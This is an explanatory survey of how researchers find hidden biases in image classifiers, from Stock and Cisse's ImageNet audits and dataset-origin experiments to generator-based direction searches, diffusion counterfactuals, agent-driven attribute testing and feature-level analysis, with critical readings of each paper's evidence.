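Stock and Cisse instead examined the network's behaviour by altering photographs in tiny steps designed to change its answer. Among basketball photographs whose label survived ten steps, about 78% included a black person and 44% a white person. Among those whose label changed after one step, about 20% included a black person and 90% a white person. They also found pairs of similar pictures on the internet that differed mainly in the players' skin colour. A ResNet-101 labelled all the pictures with black players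 "basketball" and gave the others different labels. The pairs are weaker evidence than the percentages because they were chosen by hand and may have differed in other details.

One explanation they suggest is that black people appear more often in this class than in ImageNet's other classes. If so, the classifier learned to rely on skin colour for the same reason it learned to rely on the feeder.

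Stock and Cisse's method selected photographs without anyone first naming a suspected attribute, but people still had to notice what the photographs had in common. Stock and Cisse write that they focused on racial biases "because a human can easily spot them". They also found that the network often predicted "traffic light" for street lamps against a blue sky, an association that an auditor would be unlikely to suspect in advance.

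### Signals people cannot see

Even an auditor who looks through thousands of pictures may miss the signal a network uses. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) compared people and networks on the task of naming the dataset a picture came from. It used three large collections of internet images. YFCC contains photographs from Flickr, while CC and DataComp contain captioned images from across the web. A network trained on a million pictures from each collection named the source of new pictures with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A network with only 7,000 weights reached 72.4%, while a ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights.

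Twenty volunteers, all with a background in machine learning, tried the same task. Each classified 100 pictures, with no time limit and unrestricted access to labelled examples. Eleven scored between 40% and 45%, seven between 45% and 50%, and two above 50%, for a mean of 45.4%. Guessing on 100 pictures would usually score between 24% and 43%, so many of the individual scores are barely distinguishable from luck, although the group clearly beat chance. The 14 volunteers with experience in computer vision did no better than the rest. Nine of them had estimated beforehand how well a network would do, and six of those said 80%. They expected a learnable difference between the collections but could not find most of it themselves.

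The volunteers said they used cues such as people and scenery for YFCC and white backgrounds for DataComp. Researchers still disagree about what the networks used. Liu and He suspected that the networks relied on low-level traces of image processing, so they blurred the pictures, added noise, changed the colours and reduced the resolution. Accuracy mostly stayed above 75%, so they concluded that such traces were not the main factor.

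Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that these checks missed a trace left by resizing. The collections contain pictures of different sizes, and resizing a picture to the network's input size leaves a pattern that depends on its original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou took networks trained to identify which collection a picture came from and gave them 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of the textures to DataComp. When the researchers shrank every picture to 112 pixels and enlarged it again before training, accuracy fell from about 85% to about 70%.

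These experiments show that networks use traces of resizing, but they don't establish Saleknia and Sabokrou's further claim that the collections have nearly the same content. The two researchers grouped the pictures by content without using the dataset labels, and the groups matched the datasets only 46.95% of the time. But grouping finds the largest differences between pictures, which need not be the differences between collections. A simple classifier trained on the same features with dataset labels reached 66.91%.

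Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, provide better evidence about content. They had a model describe each picture in one sentence, which can carry hardly any trace of resizing, and trained a text classifier on the descriptions alone. The classifier identified the right collection 63.8% of the time. They also replaced every picture with a single block of its average colour, and a network still identified the right collection 48.5% of the time, slightly more often than the volunteers did with the whole picture.

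The volunteers therefore missed visible differences as well as invisible traces. Much of the difference between the collections lay in how often visible features occurred, such as certain levels of brightness and kinds of objects. A network can learn small differences in frequency from a million examples of each collection, far more than a volunteer could realistically study. An auditor looking for biases in an ImageNet classifier has the same disadvantage. Networks can also recognise images from ImageNet itself. When Liu and He included it with YFCC and CC, accuracy rose to 92.7%.

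#### Traces of the camera

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for signals of this kind in 47 encoders. They photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to search a set of pictures for the other photograph of the same subject, which always came from the other type of camera. Some encoders almost always succeeded when the wrong candidates also came from the other type, but succeeded less than 85% of the time when the wrong candidates came from the same type as the given photograph. Encoders trained on captioned pictures were affected most.

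Stojnić and colleagues then asked where this sensitivity comes from. They froze each encoder and trained a simple classifier on its feature vectors to identify how a photograph was taken or processed. The table gives the classifier's accuracy, in percent, for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In the last column, training included extra random colour changes, blurring and conversion to grey.

| Property | Possible answers | Guessing | Usual training | Training with extra distortions |
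|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 6 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 30.7 |
| Resizing | 3 | 33.3 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Camera manufacturer | 9 | 11.1 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| Aperture (size of the lens opening) | 17 | 5.9 | 11.9 | 11.1 |

A feature vector can contain such information without affecting which class the classifier chooses. To measure the effect, the researchers labelled each test photograph according to the most similar training photographs. In one condition, training photographs of the correct class shared the test photograph's JPEG setting and all others had a different one. In the other, they reversed this. For the usual ResNet-50, accuracy differed by 2.7 points between conditions, and by 4.2 points when they varied resizing instead. These arrangements are extreme, so the effect on an ordinary ImageNet classifier is real but small, much smaller than the effect of backgrounds that Xiao and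 colleagues measured.

Stojnić and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to links between a photograph's subject and its processing. The association between class and JPEG settings, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), is 0.047 in the 1,000-class ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive, though their training recipes also differed slightly. The experiment with re-saved photographs supports the same explanation, because sensitivity grew with the strength of the link. The link also made networks more sensitive to resizing and camera manufacturer, which the researchers had not tied to any class. They found similar links with camera settings in a large collection of captioned web pictures, where photographs of football, for example, tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

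Both studies describe these traces as largely imperceptible, but neither tested whether people can see them. Someone comparing two versions of a photograph side by side might notice heavy compression, but someone browsing a class is much less likely to notice that its pictures were compressed slightly more than average.

A developer choosing by accuracy on ImageNet's validation photographs would have rejected the network trained with extra distortions, which scored 77.3%, against 78.2% with the usual training. But the distortions left the network encoding less about the camera, and they raised its accuracy from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions, and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. Reduced sensitivity to cameras probably explains only part of these gains, because the distortions also discourage reliance on colour and fine texture.

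### What a benchmark score measures

The score also depends on whether the labels are right. Stock and Cisse collected every validation image that a ResNet-101 had misclassified and asked five crowd workers whether the predicted class was "relevant" to the image. If answers accepted by at least four of the five workers count as correct, the network's error falls from 22.69% to 9.47%. In many of the accepted cases, the image shows several objects and the network had named one that the label left out.

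The 9.47% error rate is probably too low. Stock and Cisse did not recheck the answers that ImageNet had marked correct, so their procedure could only remove errors. "Relevant" is also a generous standard. When they altered photographs imperceptibly to make the network fail, the same judging reduced its error rate from 92.04% to 76.78%, which means workers accepted about one in six of the answers that ImageNet had marked wrong. Some of those answers may have named another object in the picture, but others may only have seemed plausible.

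Volkov and colleagues also relabelled the images that networks had classified correctly, and their new labels changed scores much less. The labels raised accuracy by 0.05 to 1.2 points for four classifiers trained with labelled images, and by 5 to 6 points for three general-purpose models that handle both text and images.

EVA-02, the most accurate model they tested, improved the least, from 91.33% to 91.38%. Under the new labels, some of its answers became correct and almost as many others became wrong. The published figures imply that EVA-02 gave the original label for at least a third of the images where the annotators had rejected it. Some of these errors are probably confusions that people and networks share. But a network trained on labels with the same systematic mistakes would also repeat them, and the original validation set would count them as correct.

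Label errors also affect the test sets that researchers use to expose biases. Volkov and colleagues took images on which two strong models gave the same answer and measured how often the label differed from that answer. The rate was 2.6% for ImageNet with its new labels, restricted to the classes found in ImageNet-A, and 14.8% for ImageNet-A. Choosing photographs because classifiers fail on them also tends to select mislabeled ones, so some of a network's apparent failures on such a set may be correct answers.

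Small differences between benchmark scores are therefore poor evidence that one network is better than another. The ResNet-101 and another network, DenseNet-161, had almost the same error under the original labels, 22.69% and 22.85%. After Stock and Cisse's workers judged the mistakes, the errors were 9.47% and 10.87%. Better labels make such comparisons more accurate, but they do not show which evidence a network used. A correctly classified basketball photograph counts the same whether the ResNet-101 recognised the ball or responded to the player's skin colour.

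## How can an image generator reveal a bias that nobody guessed?

Li and Xu reverse the usual audit, which begins with a guess about the bias. Their algorithm searches a generator's latent space for a gradual change to the image that moves the classifier's probability as much as possible. A person then looks at the images and names what changed.

### An attribute as a direction

Researchers who used generators to edit images had found that a flat boundary in the latent space can separate the values of an attribute. On one side of it, for example, the lists of numbers produce young faces, and on the other side old ones. Mathematicians call such a boundary a hyperplane. It is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. In any number of dimensions it consists of all points $z$ for which

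$$w_b^\top z + o_b = 0$$

The normal vector $w_b$ is perpendicular to the boundary, and the offset $o_b$ sets the boundary's position. Moving along $w_b$ is the shortest way across the boundary, so it should change the attribute and little else.

The image editors located their boundaries with labelled examples. An unknown bias has no labels, so Li and Xu start from a random hyperplane and use the classifier's responses to improve it. In each round, the algorithm draws a random point $z$ and moves it onto the hyperplane:

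$$z_{\text{proj}} = z - \frac{w_b^\top z + o_b}{\lVert w_b\rVert^2}\,w_b$$

It then generates $N$ traversal images at evenly spaced distances $\alpha_i$ on both sides of the hyperplane:

$$I_i = G\!\left(z_{\text{proj}} + \alpha_i \frac{w_b}{\lVert w_b\rVert}\right)$$

For cats and scenes, $N$ is 6 and $\alpha_i$ runs from −3 to 3. The classifier gives the class a probability $p_i$ for each image, and the total-variation loss measures how much that probability changes from one image to the next:

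$$L_V = -\log\left(\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\lvert p_{i+1}-p_i\rvert\right)$$

Larger changes give a lower loss. The algorithm calculates how a slight tilt or shift of the hyperplane would affect the loss, then adjusts the hyperplane to lower it, and repeats this 1,000 times. The weights of the generator and the classifier stay fixed. Because the starting points vary, a direction has to affect many different cats or bedrooms to keep the loss low. The calculation needs the classifier's weights, so someone who can only submit pictures and read the answers cannot use the method as it stands.

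Three invented series show how the loss behaves.

| Probabilities for the six images | Mean step | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.80, 0.75, 0.69 | 0.056 | 2.88 |
| 0.97, 0.90, 0.97, 0.90, 0.97, 0.90 | 0.070 | 2.66 |
| 0.69, 0.83, 0.97, 0.97, 0.83, 0.69 | 0.112 | 2.19 |

In the first series the steps are 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.06. They add up to the overall drop of 0.28, as the steps in any series that only falls do. Ideally, a bias such as fur colour would produce this pattern. The second series drops by only 0.07 from start to finish, yet its loss is lower because the probability keeps moving back and forth. The loss can therefore be lower for an oscillating series than for a steady trend.

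Strict alternation is unlikely if the images change smoothly. The third series is more plausible, because a direction that distorts the cat at both ends could produce it, even if the change matches no attribute that people could name. Comparing only the first and last images would exclude such directions, but it would also miss real biases in which the classifier responds most strongly to a middle value of an attribute.

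### Excluding the class and the known biases

A large change in probability is not enough to identify a bias. For a classifier that predicts gender, few changes matter more than turning a male face into a female one, and that is the change the classifier is supposed to respond to. An auditor may also want to exclude biases that are already known. Li and Xu therefore add an orthogonalization penalty, which should push the new direction towards a right angle with the directions for the class, $w_t$, and for each known attribute $k$ in a set $K$:

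$$L_\perp = w_b^\top w_t + \sum_{k\in K} w_b^\top w_k \qquad\qquad L = L_V + \lambda L_\perp$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The directions $w_t$ and $w_k$ come from labelled images, so the method requires labels for anything it excludes, but not for the bias it is used to find.

The printed penalty uses the product of the vectors without taking absolute values or squares, so it is zero for perpendicular vectors and negative for opposite ones. Suppose all vectors have length one and $\lambda$ is 10, the value in Li and Xu's controlled tests. A direction identical to the class direction adds 10 to the loss, a perpendicular one adds nothing, and an opposite one subtracts 10. But the opposite direction produces the same images as the class direction, in reverse order. Minimising the printed formula would therefore lead to the solution that the penalty is meant to exclude.

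Li and Xu's results do not seem to fit the formula as printed, so their experiments probably used the absolute values or squares of the products. In one test, adding the penalty cut the overlap with the class direction from 0.27 to 0.10, where 1 means that the two directions coincide or are exactly opposite.

Li and Xu also discuss whether a penalty against gender could hide a bias towards hair length, since the two are correlated and their directions in the latent space may be close. They reply that the penalty only discourages overlap. When they tried to forbid overlap altogether, the search failed to find the bias. They add that the two directions may be less alike if the generator and the classifier learned from different photographs.

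The choice of latent space also affects whether a bias is found. StyleGAN, the generator Li and Xu used for faces, has two latent spaces. The first contains the random numbers that the network starts from, and the second contains a transformed version of them in which attributes are easier to separate. They found the bias towards baldness or hair length only in the second space.

### Tests with planted biases

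To test whether the search finds an existing bias, Li and Xu planted biases in classifiers by training them on skewed data from two sets of simple images. SmallNORB shows toys such as cars, planes and four-legged animals, and dSprites shows hearts, squares and ellipses. If the class was shape and the planted bias was size, for example, 90% of hearts might be large and 90% of the other shapes small. The generators were variational autoencoders, which learned to compress each image into ten numbers and rebuild it from them.

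Li and Xu report 480 experimental settings, each combining a class attribute, a planted bias and one of five generators. SmallNORB has four attributes and dSprites has five, which gives 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 settings for SmallNORB and 5 × 4 × 5 = 100 for dSprites, or 160 in total. The published percentages also fit 60 and 100. The figure of 480 may count each setting once for each of the three methods they compared.

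One of the two baselines treats each of the generator's ten numbers as a possible attribute. The other, the Hessian penalty, looks for directions whose effects on the image do not depend on one another. Both produce candidates without using the classifier. Li and Xu removed the candidate closest to the class direction, then chose the remaining candidate that changed the classifier's predictions most.

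To score a result, they measured the absolute cosine between the direction found and a reference direction that they had fitted with labels. It is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. A good result has a high cosine with the planted bias and a low one with the class. The main score, used to rank the methods in each setting, is the bias cosine minus the class cosine.

| Images | Method | Cosine with planted bias | Cosine with class | Difference | Settings led |
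|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB | Single numbers | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 17% |
| SmallNORB | Hessian penalty | 0.24 | 0.26 | −0.02 | 32% |
| SmallNORB | Li and Xu | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 52% |
| dSprites | Single numbers | 0.11 | 0.13 | −0.01 | 22% |
| dSprites | Hessian penalty | 0.23 | 0.25 | −0.02 | 41% |
| dSprites | Li and Xu | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 37% |

Li and Xu's method has the best average difference on both datasets, but the Hessian penalty does better in more settings on dSprites. Results also vary widely. On SmallNORB, the difference of 0.12 has a standard deviation of 0.21.

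They conclude that the method accurately discovers the planted bias, but a cosine of 0.23 is an angle of about 77 degrees, and 0.17 is about 80. The absolute cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages roughly $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, which is 0.25 for the ten dimensions used here. By this measure, the directions the method found were no closer to the planted bias than a random direction would have been. The method did do better than chance at avoiding the class direction, which the penalty had been given.

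Li and Xu also tested the method with parts of it switched off, and the results fit this reading. With the total-variation loss alone, the cosine with the planted bias was 0.25 on SmallNORB and 0.20 on dSprites, and the cosine with the class was 0.27 and 0.21. Adding the penalty lowered the cosine with the class to 0.10 and 0.13, but also slightly lowered the cosine with the bias. Adding the Hessian penalty instead raised the cosine with the bias to 0.27 and 0.21, but left the cosine with the class almost unchanged at 0.28 and 0.21.

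When Li and Xu strengthened the planted bias by raising the skew of the SmallNORB training data from 75% to 99%, the cosine with the bias rose only from 0.23 to 0.25. They take this as a sign that stronger biases are easier to find, but a search that was tracking the bias should have improved more.

The loss may be part of the problem, because it favors large changes in the classifier's probability, and a direction that mixes the bias with the class can change it more than the bias alone. Moving along the reference direction for the planted bias changed the probability by an average of 0.06 per step on SmallNORB and 0.03 on dSprites, while the directions found by the search changed it by 0.13 and 0.07. Li and Xu explain that the directions found by the search mix the bias with the class, so both change at once.

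But the cosine may be too strict a measure. If some of a generator's ten numbers don't affect its images, two directions can differ in those numbers and still produce the same images. In the two examples Li and Xu show, the cosine with the planted bias is only 0.13 and 0.05, yet the right attribute visibly changes, from car to plane in one and from heart to ellipse in the other. Nobody counted how often this happened across all settings.

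The method did better on faces. Li and Xu tested two gender classifiers with two StyleGAN generators. The true biases were unknown, so for each classifier they used whichever of age, smile, eyeglasses and pose changed its prediction most as a stand-in. The method's average cosine with this attribute was 0.06 for one classifier and 0.17 for the other, compared with 0.02 and 0.05 for the Hessian penalty. Random directions in the 512-dimensional latent space have an average absolute cosine of about 0.035. The 0.17 average comes mostly from a single setting that reached 0.28.

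### Biases in pretrained ImageNet and Places365 classifiers

Li and Xu then searched two ResNet-18 networks, one pretrained on ImageNet and the other on Places365. They used StyleGAN generators that each produce a single category, such as cats or bedrooms. Since a cat generator makes only cats, they assumed that the class could not change and left out the orthogonalization penalty. The table lists the examples they show, with the class probability before and after the change.

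| Classifier | Class | Change in the images | Probability of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Cat | Light fur to dark fur | 0.97 to 0.13; 0.88 to 0.29; 0.85 to 0.46; 0.98 to 0.70 |
| Places365 | Tower | Eiffel Tower to other towers | 0.99 to 0.78; 0.91 to 0.73; 0.97 to 0.69; 0.95 to 0.57 |
| Places365 | Conference room | Table to a hollow square of tables, or none | 0.74 to 0.16; 0.44 to 0.07; 0.94 to 0.53; 0.69 to 0.14 |
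| Places365 | Bedroom | One bed to two | 0.83 to 0.20; 0.95 to 0.45; 0.50 to 0.31; 0.33 to 0.23 |
| Places365 | Bridge | No buildings behind it to buildings | 0.53 to 0.05; 0.51 to 0.15 |

Most participants in a small user study described the first four changes in the same way. The drops in probability are from selected examples and are not averages, so they show that such drops occur but not how common they are. The size of the drop also varies a lot within a class. A second bed lowered the probability of "bedroom" by 0.63 in one example and by 0.10 in another. In every tower example, the probability of "tower" stayed above one half, so the classifier still answered "tower".

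The cat result is hard to interpret because ImageNet's 1,000 classes include several kinds of cat, such as tabby, Persian and Siamese, but no general "cat". Li and Xu report the probability of the "Cat" class without explaining how they calculated it, and the instructions published with their code cover only the controlled tests. If they added up the probabilities of all the cat classes, a fall from 0.97 to 0.13 means that the network stopped recognising a cat because its fur was dark. If they used a single class such as tabby, some of the probability may have moved to another kind of cat, and it is reasonable for the tabby probability to fall when the cat is nearly black.

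Overlapping classes could also explain part of the bedroom result. Places365 has separate classes for hotel rooms and dormitory rooms, where two beds are common, so the new answer might be reasonable. Li and Xu do not report which classes gained the probability that "bedroom" lost. The bridge result looks more like a fault, because a bridge in a city is still a bridge. But the network may have switched to a class that describes the buildings.

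The assumption that the class cannot change is also weaker for scenes than for cats. If the table is removed from a conference room, a person might no longer call it a conference room.

### Limits of the search

Li and Xu acknowledge that a direction can change more than one attribute. On faces, the direction they identified as lighting also changed beards. Another direction made men balder but changed the length of women's hair, so they named it after both effects. They propose adding beards and similar attributes to the set of known attributes. That would require labels for every added attribute and would help only with attributes that somebody had already noticed were changing.

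A generator can only produce what it learned from its training images. If those images include no green cats, the search cannot show how the classifier responds to one. Li and Xu do not expect this to be a serious problem if users can train the generator on the classifier's own training data, or on a larger and more varied collection without labels. But a generator trained on the classifier's data would have the same gaps. If every feeder in that data has a hummingbird at it, the generator has no example of an empty feeder to learn from. Li and Xu also note that StyleGAN could not produce realistic pictures of complex scenes with many different objects, which restricted the search to simpler subjects.

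For cats and scenes, the researchers searched the first of StyleGAN's two latent spaces. Searching that space had not revealed the hair-length bias on faces. Their generators may therefore have been able to show more biases in the ImageNet and Places365 classifiers than the researchers reported.

The search also returns only one direction at a time, though a classifier may depend on many attributes. An auditor can add the first discovery to the known attributes and run the search again. Li and Xu suggest extending the method to search for several perpendicular directions at once. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* describes a later method for real photographs, in which Li, Hoogs and Xu trained a second network to look for multiple biases.

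Some of the changes on faces were small, such as a fall in the probability of "male" from 0.48 to 0.35. Li and Xu argue that such changes are worth reporting because they violate the fairness criterion, can alter the order in which a search engine ranks pictures, and can affect safety-critical systems, which may require more than 50% confidence before acting. With many classes, a small shift can also change which class comes first. These are good reasons to care about a small dependence, but the dependence still has to be established, because a minor flaw in a generated image could also move a probability by a few hundredths.

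### Diffusion models

Most later work replaces StyleGAN with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image emerges. They can generate complex scenes, and a single model covers many subjects. A researcher can also add some noise to a real photograph and steer the noise removal towards a version that the classifier will label differently. This version is called a counterfactual image.

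Steering an image by the classifier alone tends to fail, because tiny pixel changes can alter the classifier's output without changing anything a person would notice. Li and Xu's search mostly avoids this problem because it only moves between images the generator can produce. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, added a second classifier trained to resist such changes, which let them make realistic counterfactual images for any ImageNet classifier. But the second classifier also influences the image, so a feature that appears may partly reflect what that classifier relies on.

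Neuhaus and colleagues adapted this technique to add spurious features to ordinary photographs, which changed the prediction of a ResNet-50. They had already found these features by other means. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) instead used the classifiers' outputs to guide a search for unknown errors. It generated images on which two classifiers disagreed as much as possible, which exposed systematic mistakes in CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures.

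Two papers have removed some of the technical obstacles. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) needs no helper classifier and uses attribution methods to choose which region of the photograph to edit. *FiRe* (2026) uses a model that predicts a clean image in a single step, so the classifier can process a clean image at every stage of the editing. It also limits the edit to part of the image and stops early to avoid needless changes.

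These methods explain one photograph at a time, whereas Li and Xu's hyperplane describes a change shared by many images. Anyone using these methods to look for a bias still has to compare many pairs of images and notice what recurs. According to the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, each edit should ideally change a single concept, and the edits for one photograph should together reveal every feature that the classifier uses.

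### Letting a model make the guesses

Text-guided editors have made a different approach practical. Instead of searching for a direction and then naming it, a researcher can begin with a long list of names and test them all. Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, had a model that handles both pictures and text write the list. Their method, DiffEx, arranges the attributes in a hierarchy, for example with "beard" above particular styles of beard. An editing tool then applies each attribute $s$ to $N$ sample images $x_i$, and the attribute's score is the classifier's average output on the edited images:

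$$f(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C\big(g(x_i, s)\big)$$

Here $g$ is the editor and $C$ is the classifier's score for the class. DiffEx first tests the broad groups and keeps the few that score highest. It then tests the more specific attributes within those groups and keeps an attribute only if it scores higher than its parent. This saves a lot of computation, but it can miss a specific attribute with a strong effect if its group scores low.

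DiffEx found that adding a collar made a cat-or-dog classifier much more likely to predict "dog", perhaps because more dogs than cats wore collars in the training photographs. Adding a tractor or a dirt road shifted an urban-or-rural classifier towards "rural". DiffEx also found attributes that matter mainly in combination. Changing lip colour or eye make-up alone barely affected an age classifier, but changing both made the person appear much younger to it. Li and Xu's method has no separate test for such combinations. The cat-or-dog and urban-or-rural classifiers were custom networks with few classes, not standard ImageNet or Places365 networks.

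A named attribute is easier to understand than an unexplained series of images. A model generates the list of possible attributes, so nobody has to guess the bias, but the method can find only what is on the list. Kazimi and colleagues acknowledge that the list may be incomplete, especially in specialised fields. The edits also make unrelated changes. Fifty participants rated how well each edit avoided them, and the averages were about 3.2 out of 5 for both birds and faces.

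Later work relies on the same kind of tool. *BiasEdit* (2026) finds bias attributes automatically, then gives an existing image editor an ordinary instruction, such as to turn a young person into a young man and keep everything else the same. Neither step requires training a new generator. Generated images are also cheap. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) used 3,880 of them, at a total cost of $310, to check suspected spurious correlations in models that handle text and images. At that price, the 100,000 images needed to test one attribute across all of ImageNet's classes would cost about $8,000.

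An AI agent can also revise its guesses. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, an agent built on a language model. SAIA proposes an attribute that the classifier may rely on, generates or edits images to test it, and reads the classifier's scores. Once it reaches a conclusion, it generates new images of the object with and without the attribute. If the scores for the two sets do not differ enough, it looks for the reason and starts again. In one run, it first concluded that a model relied on educational settings to recognise teddy bears, then found that the highest scores went to pictures of children playing with the bears.

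To test SAIA, Li and colleagues built 130 object recognisers with planted biases, such as a bird recogniser that gives lower scores to birds that aren't at a beach. A language model then compared SAIA's descriptions of the strong biases with those from three simpler methods, and judged SAIA's closer to the truth 59% to 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. In ten more recognisers, each with two planted biases, SAIA found both in 80% of cases when the recogniser needed the two attributes together. When either attribute was enough, it found both in only 20%, probably because it stopped after finding the first. Finding several biases in one recogniser therefore remains difficult, as it was for Li and Xu.

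SAIA also did worse on biases that run against common associations, such as an apron recogniser that responds only to aprons worn by men. The researchers suspect that the language model's learned associations limit which biases it tests for. A numerical search like Li and Xu's does not depend on judgments about what is plausible.

### What newer generators still get wrong

Improved image editors still change things they should not. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) used a text-guided editor to change the apparent sex of people in photographs. The researchers had judged earlier editing methods unreliable because they altered other attributes, but they still had to filter the new edits, keeping those that changed the intended attribute and preserved the others.

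Combinations that are rare in the training images also remain a problem. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes attempts to add beards to women in celebrity photographs. One diffusion method changed the classifier's answer about 75% of the time, but the beards looked pasted on. The paper's own method had learned which attributes occur together, and it tended to leave the face unchanged. Its images are more plausible, but finding biases often requires unusual combinations, such as a feeder with no hummingbird.

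## How can a classifier's internal features be searched for biases?

If a classifier relies on feeders to recognise hummingbirds, at least one of its internal features, or some combination of them, must change in value when a feeder appears, because the logit for "hummingbird" is a weighted sum of those features. Researchers can look for such features directly, without a generator. The main obstacle is the number of pairs of feature and class, which is about two million for a ResNet-50 with 2,048 unlabelled features and ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Researchers have to cut this number down and then work out which of the remaining features respond to something other than the object.

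### Ranking single features

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, ranked features by how much they add to a class's logit on average. For each class $k$, they took the training images that a network assigned to the class, averaged each feature $j$ over those images, and multiplied the average by the feature's weight:

$$\text{importance}_{kj} = w_{kj}\,\bar\phi_j^{(k)}$$

The researchers kept the five most important features for each class. An earlier method instead looked for features associated with the classifier's mistakes, so it missed spurious features that helped the classifier reach the right answer.

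Five workers on Mechanical Turk then judged whether each feature showed the main object, a separate object or the background. They saw the five images that activated the feature most, heat maps of the active regions, and copies of the images altered to activate the feature more strongly. They also saw a definition of the class and three sample photographs. The altered copies help when a heat map covers two things. In one example, the map covered a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the feature responded to the wires. Singla and Feizi counted a feature as spurious if most workers chose a separate object or the background, and as "core" if most chose the main object.

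The study covered 232 classes, mainly ones that classifiers find especially easy or especially hard. With five features per class, that made 1,160 tasks. The workers judged 160 features spurious, spread over 93 classes, including all five features for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt". Spurious features were more common among those ranked fourth and fifth than among those ranked higher, so examining more features per class would probably have revealed more spurious ones.

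To see whether ordinary classifiers depend on these features, Singla and Feizi added noise to the regions that the heat maps marked. A standard ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of pictures of drakes. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered that accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on a core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Drakes are an extreme case, since over all the classes the two kinds of noise did about the same damage to each of the four networks tested. The experiment does not show whether water without a drake would produce the answer "drake", which is what makes a feature harmful in Neuhaus and colleagues' sense.

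The method misses some biases because workers judge whether a feature lies on the object. They would have called the shade of a cat's fur core, for example, because it is on the cat. Singla and Feizi warn that the method may not work for signals without a particular location in the image, such as gender or race.

### Directions of variation within a class

A feeder need not correspond to a single feature, so Neuhaus and colleagues searched for combinations of features. They used principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique for finding the directions in which data varies most. They call their version class-wise neural PCA.

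It begins by multiplying each feature by its weight for class $k$:

$$\psi_k(x) = \big(w_{k1}\phi_1(x),\; w_{k2}\phi_2(x),\; \dots\big)$$

The entries of this vector add up to the logit, apart from the constant $c_k$. The weighting shrinks features that the class hardly uses, so variation in them has little effect on the later steps.

The next step is to compute $\psi_k$ for every training image of the class, subtract the class average $\bar\psi_k$, and find the main directions of variation, $v_1, v_2, \dots$. These are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. They have length one and are at right angles to each other. Any image's difference from the average is a sum of steps along them. With $j$ running over the entries of each vector, the length of the step along $v_l$ is

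$$s_l(x) = \sum_j v_{lj}\,\big(\psi_{kj}(x)-\bar\psi_{kj}\big)$$

A step of length one changes the logit by the sum of the entries of $v_l$, so the whole step changes it by

$$\alpha_l(x) = s_l(x)\,\sum_j v_{lj}$$

PCA leaves open which end of a direction is positive, but this doesn't matter, because reversing $v_l$ changes the sign of both factors. The logit is then

$$f_k(x) = \underbrace{\sum_j \bar\psi_{kj} + c_k}_{\text{average image of the class}} + \sum_l \alpha_l(x)$$

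For example, the toy network from earlier has "hummingbird" weights of 2 for beak and wings, 1.5 for red plastic and 0.5 for foliage. An empty feeder in a garden produces the features (0, 2, 1), so the weighted features are (0, 3, 0.5) and the logit is 3.5. Suppose that the weighted features of the hummingbird training images average (3, 1, 0.5), which sums to 4.5. The feeder picture differs from this average by (−3, 2, 0). Suppose also that feeder pictures tend to have more foliage, so that one main direction combines red plastic with foliage.

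| Direction | Step length | Logit change per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic and foliage together, (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 1.6 | 1.4 | +2.24 |
| Beak and wings, (1, 0, 0) | −3.0 | 1.0 | −3.00 |
| Plastic without foliage, (0, 0.6, −0.8) | 1.2 | −0.2 | −0.24 |
| **Sum** | | | **−1.00** |

Subtracting 1.00 from the average of 4.5 gives the logit of 3.5. The missing bird lowers the logit by 3, and the feeder direction adds most of that back. Without the feeder direction's contribution, the logit would be 1.26, and the network would predict "bee", whose logit is 1.5. SpuFix, Neuhaus and colleagues' repair method, subtracts contributions of this kind.

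### Drawing a direction

In a real network the directions have no names. To find out what one stands for, Neuhaus and colleagues looked at the training images with the highest $\alpha_l$ and also had the network draw the direction. They started from a uniformly grey image $g$ and searched for the small change $\delta$ that raised $\alpha_l$ most:

$$z_l = g + \underset{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le 30}{\arg\max}\;\alpha_l(g+\delta)$$

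A change of this size, spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, would shift each colour value by about 8% of its range. Singla and Feizi had altered photographs in which the feature was already active, whereas these drawings start from a grey image. One of the drawings for "hummingbird" showed a feeder and no bird. A grey image contains neither, so whatever appears in the drawing comes from the network.

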